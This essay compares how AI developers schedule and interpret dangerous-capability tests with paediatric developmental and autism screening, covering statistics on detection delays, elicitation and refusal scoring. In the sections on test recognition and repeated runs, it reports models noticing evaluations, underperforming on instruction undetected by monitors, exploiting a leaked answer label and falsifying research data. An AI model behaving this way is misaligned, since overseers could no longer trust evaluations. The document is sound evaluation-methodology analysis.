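The measurement error may be much larger than 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would put six months' growth between about 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, the interval in the example would shrink to less than two months. A given model's distance from a threshold is therefore less certain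 than the pace of growth, which is fairly well known.

The same proportional rise in time horizon can be a larger or smaller step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold rises. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty increases almost regularly with task length, so the calculation suits leading models better than weak ones. A developer whose models are still in that range could see their measured horizon rise sharply between two tests.

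Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI does in practice. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If Naam is right, developers who schedule tests by time horizons will test too often for abilities that depend on messy, open-ended work. That schedule may still be right for testing the ability to find security flaws in software, which is closer to the benchmark tasks. Developers can test for different dangers at different intervals.

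The pace may also change again. According to METR's assessment of Anthropic, six months there now brings about as much progress as a year did at the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists no observed bottleneck to further acceleration among the assessment's central conclusions. In paediatrics, by contrast, the gap between general screens widens from nine months to twelve, which suits children because a year changes a toddler proportionally less than it changes a baby.

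All these figures are based on smooth growth, but a single company's progress may come in steps. If it trains one large model every six months, a test halfway between models may find nothing new, while the next model brings the whole 3.2-fold rise at once. In that case, testing the new model during training is more useful than adding another scheduled test.

### How test coverage affects the delay

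A punctual test can still miss a dangerous ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late the discovery is likely to be. They place dangers on a single scale, *y*, from mild to severe. At each level, the tests have a detection rate, *r*(*y*), which is high where evaluators have many good tests. The evaluators' estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest level that any test has demonstrated. Once the system's true level, *y*ₜ, has passed a threshold, *y*\*, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

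chance of detection = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

The integral adds up the test coverage between the threshold and the system's true level. It is zero when the system crosses the threshold, so detection always comes later. The length of the delay depends on the coverage just above the threshold.

In the paper's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and the system advances by one unit per time step. The results imply detection rates of 2 for thorough tests and 0.5 for sparse ones. One step past the threshold, the thorough tests have an 86% chance of having revealed the crossing and the sparse ones 39%. Bova and colleagues then cut the coverage to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, as if evaluators had run out of money for harder tests:

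| Coverage | Thorough tests: crossings missed | Thorough tests: average delay | Sparse tests: crossings missed | Sparse tests: average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale | Almost none | 0.5 steps | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Very thin from level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

When coverage gets worse, the average delay in detecting a threshold crossing falls, but only because many crossings that would have been found late are now missed, and the average leaves those out. A developer who judged a testing schedule by how quickly it had caught past problems could mistake worse coverage for an improvement.

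These delays assume continuous testing, and testing on a schedule adds a wait. If a crossing is equally likely at any point in a six-month interval, the average wait is three months. If one step equals one doubling, or 3.6 months, thorough tests would detect a crossing after about 4.8 months on average and sparse tests after about 8.4. Moving from sparse to thorough tests therefore saves 3.6 months, while halving the interval to three months saves only 1.5. This supports Anthropic's reason for abandoning the three-month schedule, provided that the staff spend the extra time on better tests.

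Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when competition reduces spending on new tests. Early spending pays for tests of dangers that no system has reached yet, so the estimates stay accurate for a while. Once systems advance beyond what those tests cover, the estimates quickly fall far behind. The accurate period makes this worse because people may conclude that they understand the dangers just before the tests stop covering them.

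One proposal is to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only current abilities lets errors build up, while evaluators who test only for a distant threshold don't see the trend towards it and may have no response ready. Evaluators who start late also have to build the same coverage in less time and with less evidence about the trend.

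The numbers are only illustrative. The calculation assumes no false alarms and a single scale of danger, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer detection rates from real evaluations. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for choosing a date.

### Changes that no release date marks

A release is a convenient time to test, like a routine check-up, because the staff have a finished version and a decision to make, but it is also when they are least patient. Bova and colleagues point out that a developer who can guess a rival's release date has a soft deadline, which puts pressure on testing time. A model can also become more dangerous without a release.

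New tools are the clearest case of a change that can occur without a new model version. Anthropic's six-month rule covered them because it applied to existing models. A rule that requires testing only for new versions does not cover them, unless monitoring after release detects the change.

Falling prices can also make an earlier assessment out of date. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult step in 5% of attempts, and an attacker can recognise a success. Ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. If the price per attempt falls by four fifths, the same money buys 50 attempts and the chance rises to 92%. The model hasn't changed since the experts examined it, but they may have based their conclusion on what ten attempts could achieve.

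Internal use is the most serious gap in a rule that ties testing to releases. A company's staff may work with a model for months before customers can. Anthropic warns that a misaligned system with wide access inside an AI company could influence how the company trains later models and tamper with the evidence about their safety. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model.

Google does some risk management throughout development, but it ties the mandatory full assessment to the first external release. Anthropic's 30-day limit covers internal models, but it starts when the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, which could be well after staff began using it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on a review process before internal deployment. Reviewing a model at that point is better because the developer can still keep it away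 from sensitive systems if the result is bad.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If a company in this position keeps building models and using them internally, a rule that ties testing to public release stops producing tests just when the company is most concerned. A child who misses a check-up is screened at the next one, but an unreleased model may have no next occasion for testing unless tests are scheduled by date.

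### How a bad schedule shows itself

The clearest sign of a problem with testing is a model that is below the alert threshold at one assessment and above the capability threshold at the next. Either the interval was too long for the buffer between the two thresholds, or the earlier test was wrong. In paediatrics, the equivalent is a child who passes one screen and is diagnosed before the next is due. A clinic can count such children, but an AI developer will have too few cases for a count to be informative, so it needs to investigate each one.

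Forecasts can give an earlier warning. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to informally forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results by the next round of testing. If the results keep exceeding the forecasts, the schedule is too slow, even if no model has crossed a threshold yet. The developer should write each forecast down before the new results come in, because its staff may otherwise misremember what they expected.

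If most of the important findings come from unscheduled tests, the scheduled ones are too far apart. Tests can also be too close together, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule, and repeating the same ageing tests adds little.

Sometimes a later report shows that an earlier one was wrong, but more frequent testing would not have helped. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a correction in the company's August risk report. The filters, which are meant to block help with biological weapons, had been off in exchanges with contractors for 11 months, nearly twice the longest interval Anthropic now allows between reports, and the company downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The fault was in a safeguard rather than a capability test, and Anthropic would have missed it even with monthly reports if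 nobody had checked that the filters were on.

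## Getting a trustworthy result from the test

Even on a well-chosen date, a score is only useful if it reflects what the child or the model can do. Many things can push it too low. A toddler may be tired or shy, and a model may get a badly worded prompt, refuse to answer or hold back. Because a low score flags a child but clears a model, the same flaw in testing has opposite effects:

| | Child | AI model |
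|---|---|---|
| Score below true ability | Unnecessary referral | Dangerous ability missed |
| Score above true ability | Delay missed | Unnecessary full assessment |

Suppose a test is perfect except that one subject in ten performs far below its real ability. If 20 of 1,000 children are delayed, the test flags all 20, but it also flags 98 of the other 980. If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, it flags only 18 and raises no false alarms. The test makes far more errors with children, but specialists will discover them because all 98 families turn up for an appointment. Nobody has a reason to examine the two dangerous models that passed. A poor test therefore brings a clinic complaints about wasted appointments, but it gives an AI company a clean record that the company has little commercial reason to question.

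### Asking the parent or watching the child

A tired toddler may perform poorly on a test, so most general screens instead ask a parent, who has seen the child on hundreds of ordinary days. A clinician who tests the child directly doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but sees only how the child performs that morning. Some parents misread a question or have no other child to compare with, and a parent who gives credit too generously can cause the screen to miss a delay.

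*Sensitivity and Specificity of Developmental Surveillance and Autism Screening* (Bernie, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of evidence in the Watch Me Grow study in south-west Sydney, an area with many disadvantaged families and many languages. Parents of 165 children aged about 20 months answered the ASQ-3, a version of the M-CHAT, and the PEDS, which asks about parents' concerns. Clinicians then tested every child directly and found a probable disability in 43, meaning a very low score on a test of early learning, a raised score on a structured autism assessment, or both.

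| What counts as positive | Affected children missed | Other children flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDS | 12 of 43 | 51 of 122 | 72% | 58% |
| PEDS and ASQ-3 | 21 of 43 | 16 of 122 | 51% | 87% |
| PEDS or M-CHAT | 9 of 43 | 53 of 122 | 79% | 57% |
| PEDS, plus either ASQ-3 or M-CHAT | 18 of 43 | 17 of 122 | 58% | 86% |

Health services in New South Wales used the second of these rules until 2017. Compared with the PEDS alone, it gave 35 fewer children a false alarm but missed nine more who needed help. Of the 127 children who passed, one in six had a probable disability. Using the M-CHAT in place of the ASQ-3 found three more affected children but gave one more false alarm.

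The sensitivities are probably a little too high, because children who had passed the PEDS were less likely to get the full assessment than those who hadn't. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the 565 children who took the PEDS lowers its sensitivity to about 64% and the two-step rule's to about 45%. Bernie and colleagues conclude that no combination of these questionnaires is highly accurate before age two, and they recommend repeating them until preschool.

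Language may have affected both the parents' answers and the clinicians' test results. Parents of 72 children answered the PEDS in a language other than English, mostly Arabic, using translated forms and, where necessary, an interpreter who read out the questions. Bernie and colleagues suspect that some parents still understood the questions differently. They found no significant difference in accuracy between language groups, but with 43 affected children they could only have detected a large one. The clinicians tested all the children in English. A child who mostly heard Arabic at home may have scored low for that reason alone, and the questionnaires would then have been wrongly counted as missing a disability.

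### Drawing out a model's best performance

Nobody can tell evaluators how well a model performs at its best, so they have to draw out its best performance themselves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can only establish a lower bound on ability, since a model that fails a task might succeed if the testers used better tools. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in the original test. When another team gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

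That model is now several generations old, but testers still have to decide when to stop a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to find a way to break into a web browser without expert help. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The browser version it broke into turned out to lack some protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

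*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes the common remedies for weak elicitation. Evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, since even attackers with few resources can often get around a normal model's refusals. They give it tools and plenty of computing time, and they may train it further on the dangerous skill. They also try to distinguish failures that better prompting would fix from real limits on what the model can do.

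Some of this is now routine. Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, without the usual training to refuse, could run influence campaigns, and it fell well short of running one by itself. The normal version refused, so its results would not have shown what it could do. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, but tests behaviour in areas such as mental health at the lowest setting, because that is closer to what most users get.

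The effort a test requires depends on who might misuse the model. Evaluators have to do better than the attackers, and Barnett and Thiergart think this is probably achievable against amateurs but perhaps not against a state. If someone steals the model's weights, evaluators lose any advantage they had from special access. Outsiders also often find improvements soon after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

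The UK's AI Security Institute accepts inability as an argument that a weak model is safe, but thinks confidence in that argument should fall as test results approach a threshold. This is sensible because better elicitation can more easily close a small gap than a large one. The review *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers underestimate their models through poor elicitation, and publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

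### How to score a refusal

When a toddler refuses to stack blocks, the clinician can ask whether the child does it at home. An evaluator has to choose how to score a model's refusal, and that choice can determine the result.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical problems in making biological weapons. Experts scored 80%, which OpenAI used as a guide to where concern should begin. The published scores imply that the model got 38 right and 6 wrong, and declined to give full answers to the other 16. Counting those 16 as failures gives 63%, which is below the experts' score. Leaving them out gives 86%, and counting them as successes gives 90%.

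OpenAI reports both the lowest and the highest figure. Counting refusals as successes errs on the side of caution, as paediatricians do when they refer a child who won't cooperate, but it also makes a model that refuses more look more capable. A LessWrong commentary, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that this explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores.

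Testing a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of this guesswork. OpenAI tested one on three newer biology tests meant for its higher Critical threshold. It scored slightly better than the ordinary version on two and slightly worse on the third, and stayed below the threshold on all three. Refusals had evidently not hidden much of the ordinary version's ability on those tests.

Outside testers seldom have such a version. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the prompts that independent evaluators sent to Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, only a separate log entry recorded the switch. An evaluator who didn't search the logs would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5, much as if someone testing a child had recorded some of a younger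 sibling's results as the child's.

### Questions the model has seen before

Scores can also be too high. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published flaws in a browser component, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model's memory of published flaws had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used that.

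OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and discovered two previously unknown flaws, so memory cannot have been the main explanation. Rebuilding a test takes more work than discounting a suspicious score, but a developer that only discounts the score may dismiss a real ability.

Contamination normally produces a false alarm, which is the safer error. But it can produce a miss when a developer compares a new model with an old one. If the old model scored 95% partly from memory and the new one scores 95% through skill, the comparison shows no change, and the developer may skip the new model's full assessment.

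A test can give away its answers in other ways. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't told that exactly one was right, but some versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". OpenAI discovered the leak by reading transcripts and has decided to retire the test.

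Training aimed at a test also raises scores, and whether that is dangerous depends on what the test measures. If a developer trains a model on biology questions like those in the screen, the model may be flagged without being much use in a laboratory. If a developer trains it to refuse a known list of harmful requests, it may pass a test of refusals and still comply when someone rewords them. The second case is like a parent drilling a child on stacking blocks for a week before the check-up. To address this second problem, OpenAI used an attacking model that it had kept out of training to write half the prompts in its fixed tests of resistance to manipulation.

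### Models that recognise a test

Toddlers often behave differently in a clinic, but they don't know what the test is for and have no interest in passing it. AI models can detect that they are being tested, and may change their behaviour as a result.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in the reasoning it wrote down before answering. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more such remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. Sonnet 5 also appeared to distinguish tests from real use internally most of the time, though so far this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

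Deliberate underperformance is the most worrying possibility for a capability screen, because the model would pass when it shouldn't. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on instruction without being caught, even by monitors designed to look for it. This finding doesn't establish that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests.

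OpenAI also checked whether recognising tests could explain this good behaviour. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, and Astra's actions drew 53% fewer serious warnings. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

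Extra training on a task can bring out an ability that a model is holding back, at least where people can supply good examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this fails for skills no human has, since there is nothing to train on. When screening children, parents' reports help because parents see their children outside the test. The nearest equivalent for a model is records of ordinary use. These can reveal bad habits but provide little evidence about rare dangerous skills, because very few users ask for help with a weapon.

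### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the elicitation is good, the questions are new and the model still fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 failures this gives 9.5%, because a model that succeeded 9.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row. A good approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table also shows what each bound would mean if an attacker could make 100 attempts.

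| Failures without a success | Upper bound on success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The true rate may be zero in every row, but the test cannot prove it. Evaluators need to make many more attempts than they expect an attacker to make. If they make the same number and always fail, the attacker's chance of success could still be as high as 95%.

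Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a clean result, one with no harmful answers, is informative. On a test of 520 prompts, a clean result favours a 0.5% rate of harmful answers over a 1% rate by a factor of about 14, but favours a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by a factor of only 1.3. A single harmful answer would still favour 0.5% over 1%, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five on average. But it would favour 0.1% over 0.05%, by a factor of about 1.5. Keeping the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% takes 299 prompts at a 1% rate and 2,995 at a 0.1% rate, which is more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined.

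These figures assume independence, which repeated attempts at the same question don't have. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (tries per question − 1) × correlation]

Suppose the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 questions. If tries at the same question have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. With a correlation of 1, the extra tries add nothing and the bound goes back to 9.5%. The size of the correction is approximate, but positive correlation certainly raises the bound. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, Kaur would count them as one attempt.

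*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) presents a formal version of this kind of test. The evaluators choose a success rate that would be dangerous, and conclude that the ability is absent only if the results would be unlikely at that rate. Evaluators can also use a sequential test, which reassesses the evidence after each attempt and stops once it is strong enough either way. This takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the ability is truly absent.

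Suppose evaluators want to tell a 10% success rate from a 1% one, with at most a 5% risk of error in either direction. A fixed-length test needs 61 attempts. A sequential test can stop after 31 straight failures and takes about 40 attempts on average if the true rate is 1%. A single early success adds about 26 attempts to the test rather than ending it.

Testing for many abilities at once requires a stricter standard for each test. If a model had 20 dangerous abilities and each test had a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one could reach 64%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 597 straight failures for each ability instead of 299.

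Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published results. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that an ability was absent were too small to support the claim at the level the accompanying policy implied. The models may well have lacked the abilities, but a test of, say, ten attempts that all fail can only rule out success rates above 26%.

Even many failures are little evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers could have drawn it out if it were there. Kaur therefore asks testers to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. If they succeed with the control nine times in ten, and would wrongly find the ability in a harmless model one time in ten, a single failure lowers the odds that a new model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If they succeed with the control only half the time, the factor is 1.8.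 Paediatric researchers do much the same when they try out a screen on children with a known delay. Kaur reports that AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed with them.

A positive control would also partly answer the complaint about poor elicitation, because outsiders could see how good the testers were. But it would make the testing look more reliable than it was if the new model recognised tests and the control didn't.

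These calculations apply only to the tasks in the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so they ask a model questions about related laboratory work. Repeating the questions cannot show how well they represent the real task. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, an ICML paper by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, finds that results on some tasks can guarantee something about a whole family of tasks only under certain conditions.

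### Testing the same model thousands of times

Developers have a major advantage over paediatricians because they can start thousands of copies of a model from the same state, with no memory of one another's attempts, and change one detail at a time. A child who retakes a test a week later has had some practice and may be bored with it, and nobody could give a toddler the same test a thousand times.

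Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the number of runs matters. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding nothing. When Apollo changed the prompts to explain the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 0.015%. These tests measured behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to a test of ability that can be run and scored automatically.

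Repeating a test only reduces errors that vary from run to run. If the testers gave the model the wrong tools, every copy has them, and if one copy recognises the test, many of the others probably will too. Apollo did not regard its low counts as substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to work with it.

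Some of the most informative tests are too expensive to repeat thousands of times, such as the break-in that took Astra 29 hours, or a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. For these, Kaur counts a repeat as independent only if nothing carries over from earlier runs, for example with a different tester. Separate teams are also less likely to miss the same things. Paediatricians get a similar benefit when they ask a parent, a nursery teacher and a clinician about the same child.

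## Acting on a positive result

A positive result, even from a careful test, only raises the odds that the child has a delay or the model has the capability. Someone still has to find out whether the result is right and decide what to do about the child or the model in the meantime. The autism screen for toddlers is a useful example because it includes a second check.

### Three score bands

The current version of the M-CHAT is the M-CHAT-R/F, which stands for "revised, with follow-up". It is meant for children aged 16 to 30 months. A parent answers 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the child looks when someone points at something across the room. An answer that suggests autism scores one point. For 17 of the questions that answer is "no", and for the other three, such as whether the parent has ever wondered if the child is deaf, it is "yes". The official scoring instructions on the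 M-CHAT website divide the totals into three bands:

| Score | Likelihood of autism | What the clinic does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | Counts the screen as negative, and repeats it at 24 months if the child is under two |
| 3–7 | Moderate | Goes back over the answers that scored, and counts the screen as positive if two or more still do |
| 8–20 | High | Counts the screen as positive without a follow-up interview |

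A child who screens positive immediately gets two referrals, one for early intervention and one for diagnostic evaluation. A clinician can also refer a child in the lowest-risk band if something else suggests autism.

In the follow-up interview, someone from the clinic asks the parent for details and examples. A parent who answered that the child never points may remember, when asked, that the child points at the biscuit tin every morning. The interview covers only the answers that added to the score, so it can remove false alarms but cannot find a child whom the questionnaire missed. Children in the top band skip the interview because it would seldom bring their score below two.

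*Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* shows how much work the interview saves. Of 11,190 toddlers screened at routine visits, 459 were positive on the questionnaire, and doctors eventually diagnosed 33 of them (7%) with autism. After trained staff at community health centres did the interviews, 105 children were still positive, including all 33, which raised the predictive value to 31%.

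Of the 46 children in the top band, 20 (43%) had autism, which leaves 13 cases among the 413 children in the middle band (about 3%). If everyone in the top band stayed positive, as the official rules provide, the interview narrowed the middle band from 413 children to 59, of whom 22% had autism.

An interview takes perhaps ten minutes, so 413 interviews take about 70 hours. Kurmashev and Karaieva report that a full autism assessment took 11.5 hours of professional time in one British service. At that rate, sparing 354 children the assessment would save about 4,000 hours.

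### Accuracy in trials and in routine care

*Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014), the study that established the revised checklist, reported on 16,071 toddlers screened in Atlanta and Connecticut. A child who was still positive after the interview had a 47.5% chance of an autism diagnosis and a 94.6% chance of some developmental delay or concern. A positive result was therefore a much more reliable sign that a child needed attention than that the child had autism.

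Pooled results also look good. *Screening and diagnostic tools for autism spectrum disorder* combined six studies of the revised checklist and found a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 98%. A larger review of 50 studies, covering the different versions of the checklist, found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 94%, according to Drexel University's *A.J. Drexel Autism Institute Finds Strong Performance of Autism Screener*. Diana Robins, who developed the checklist, worked on the larger review.

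Studies that follow children for years in ordinary clinics give much lower figures. *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* reports the 14.6% predictive value mentioned at the start, from a study that followed toddlers in Philadelphia until they were between four and eight years old. The American Academy of Family Physicians gives the study's specificity as 94.9%, close to the pooled figure, but the sensitivity was less than half the pooled figure.

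| Evidence | Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value for autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta and Connecticut, 16,071 toddlers | Revised, with interview | Not established | 47.5% |
| Community health centres, 11,190 toddlers | Revised, with interview | Not established | 31% |
| Six studies pooled | Revised, with interview | 78% | 42% at a base rate of 2% |
| Fifty studies pooled | Several | 83% | About 22% at a base rate of 2% |
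| Philadelphia network, 25,999 toddlers | Older, interview available | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| Another American health system, 36,233 toddlers | Older, interview often omitted | 33.1% | 17.8% |

*Adherence to screening and referral guidelines for autism spectrum disorder in toddlers* (Wallis, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) describes the two versions as very similar in accuracy, so the older version is probably not the main reason for the gap. Follow-up matters more. In Atlanta and Connecticut, the researchers evaluated the children who were still positive after the interview, so autistic children who had passed were likely to go uncounted. The Philadelphia researchers waited years and counted those children as misses. They also counted children whose signs appeared only after the screen, which slightly understates how well the questionnaire detects signs present at screening but reflects what families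 experience.

*Autism screening at 18 months of age* reports that the M-CHAT's British predecessor, the CHAT, at first had a promisingly high predictive value, but six years later was found to have identified only 38% of the children with autism. The Transmitter's *Journal Club* reported that experts doubted the 50-study review because earlier evidence had shown that the checklist's accuracy varied with a child's age and traits. The headline said the review "oversells" the checklist. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a 2026 review of six comparative studies of the revised M-CHAT, which found very inconsistent sensitivity and persistently low predictive values.

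Doctors also often skip the follow-up interview. In Wallis and colleagues' study, also in the Philadelphia network, 3,969 toddlers scored in the middle band, and doctors did the interview for only 42% of them. Only 6% of the children who got the interview stayed positive, compared with 25% to 54% in research settings. The doctors seem to have used the interview mainly where they already suspected a false alarm. Because so many interviews were skipped, about 80% of the 2,882 children whose visit ended with a positive result were middle-band children who had never had the interview. Their results were much weaker evidence than a positive result reached under the official rules.

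### Help before a diagnosis

Lipkin and Macias advise clinicians to refer a child with a worrying screen for early intervention and specialist evaluation at the same time. Families shouldn't wait for the specialist before starting therapy, since early intervention programmes can start services before the evaluation is complete. They also advise clinicians to track referrals, because in some places only a minority of families ever reach the programme.

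This advice may seem odd when most positives are wrong about autism. Whether it makes sense depends on two costs. Acting early pays when

chance of a true case × harm from waiting > chance of a false alarm × cost of needless action

At the 14.6% predictive value from Philadelphia, acting early is justified only if the harm from waiting is nearly six times the harm from acting needlessly. An intensive therapy designed for autism might not meet that condition. But early intervention serves children with any delay, and Wallis and colleagues reported that 72.4% of the children who screened positive in the Philadelphia network had one. At that figure, acting early is justified if the harm from waiting is more than about 0.4 times the harm from acting needlessly. An unnecessary course of speech therapy uses money and time and may take a place from another child, but it is unlikely to hurt the child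 who receives it.

The same result can therefore justify one response but not another. A designer of AI tests could likewise attach inexpensive, reversible precautions to an early warning and reserve expensive ones for stronger evidence.

### Where children drop out

Many flagged children never reach a specialist. Morelli, Pati and colleagues (2014), in *Challenges to implementation of developmental screening in urban primary care*, followed 1,397 young children at four practices in Philadelphia:

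| Stage | Children | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1,397 | |
| Screened at least once | 1,184 | 85% |
| Flagged | 348 | 29% |
| Referred to early intervention | 251 | 72% |
| Completed the referral, including an evaluation by several specialists | 128 | 51% |

Only 37% of the flagged children reached the evaluation, even though these practices had trained their doctors, put the scoring into the electronic records and agreed with the local agency to share data on referrals.

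Doctors and parents both contributed to the loss of referrals. Clinicians in the practices said they trusted their own judgement more than a screening tool. Of 236 parents who remembered a recommendation for early intervention, 80% agreed with it, so disagreement explains some of the loss, but not the loss of half of all referrals. Morelli and colleagues suspect that lack of time and disconnected telephones also contributed.

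Referral for autism was even less complete in the larger study. On the day of a positive screen, doctors referred 11% of the children for an autism evaluation. Only 3.7% received all the referrals the guidelines then recommended, which were for early intervention, a hearing test and the evaluation. Wallis and colleagues could not count referrals made at other visits, so the true figures will be higher. Doctors were evidently more willing to act when the interview had confirmed the result, but even then they referred only 48% of the children for the evaluation.

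Guiding families through the process after a positive screen makes some difference. In a trial that Kurmashev and Karaieva describe, 15 of 142 children whose families received guidance from staff had an autism evaluation, compared with 5 of 133 children whose families did not. The rate was nearly three times as high with guidance, but almost nine in ten children in the guided families still had no evaluation.

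Missed appointments have no equivalent in AI testing, but a developer can still leave a worrying result without a follow-up, particularly if nobody has the job of pursuing it. Developers could copy Morelli and colleagues' table directly, recording how many alarms led to an expert examination and how many examinations led to a decision. They would soon see where their process was losing cases.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three assessments

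AI developers also investigate in stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which differ in cost and in how directly they measure the danger.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with one it has already examined, mostly on benchmarks. It can accept the new model if it is weaker than a model that was safe without any safeguards. It can also accept a model about as strong as one that specific safeguards made safe, provided the new model has the same safeguards. Developers may start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a worrying level.

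If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can do a bottleneck assessment. Experts first work out what currently stops people from causing the harm. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the obstacle might be a lack of practical laboratory skill. Testers then check whether the model can supply that skill. A model that cannot is acceptable even if it can provide a great deal of biological information, because the obstacle remains.

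A threat simulation assessment goes further by having novices attempt a harmless imitation of a large part of the attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success measures how much the model adds. This avoids relying on the experts' theory about which step is the obstacle. It can also show whether the proposed safeguards are good enough.

Such trials are slow and often imprecise. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it. The model appears to have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31, so the model might have no effect or might quadruple a novice's chance of success.

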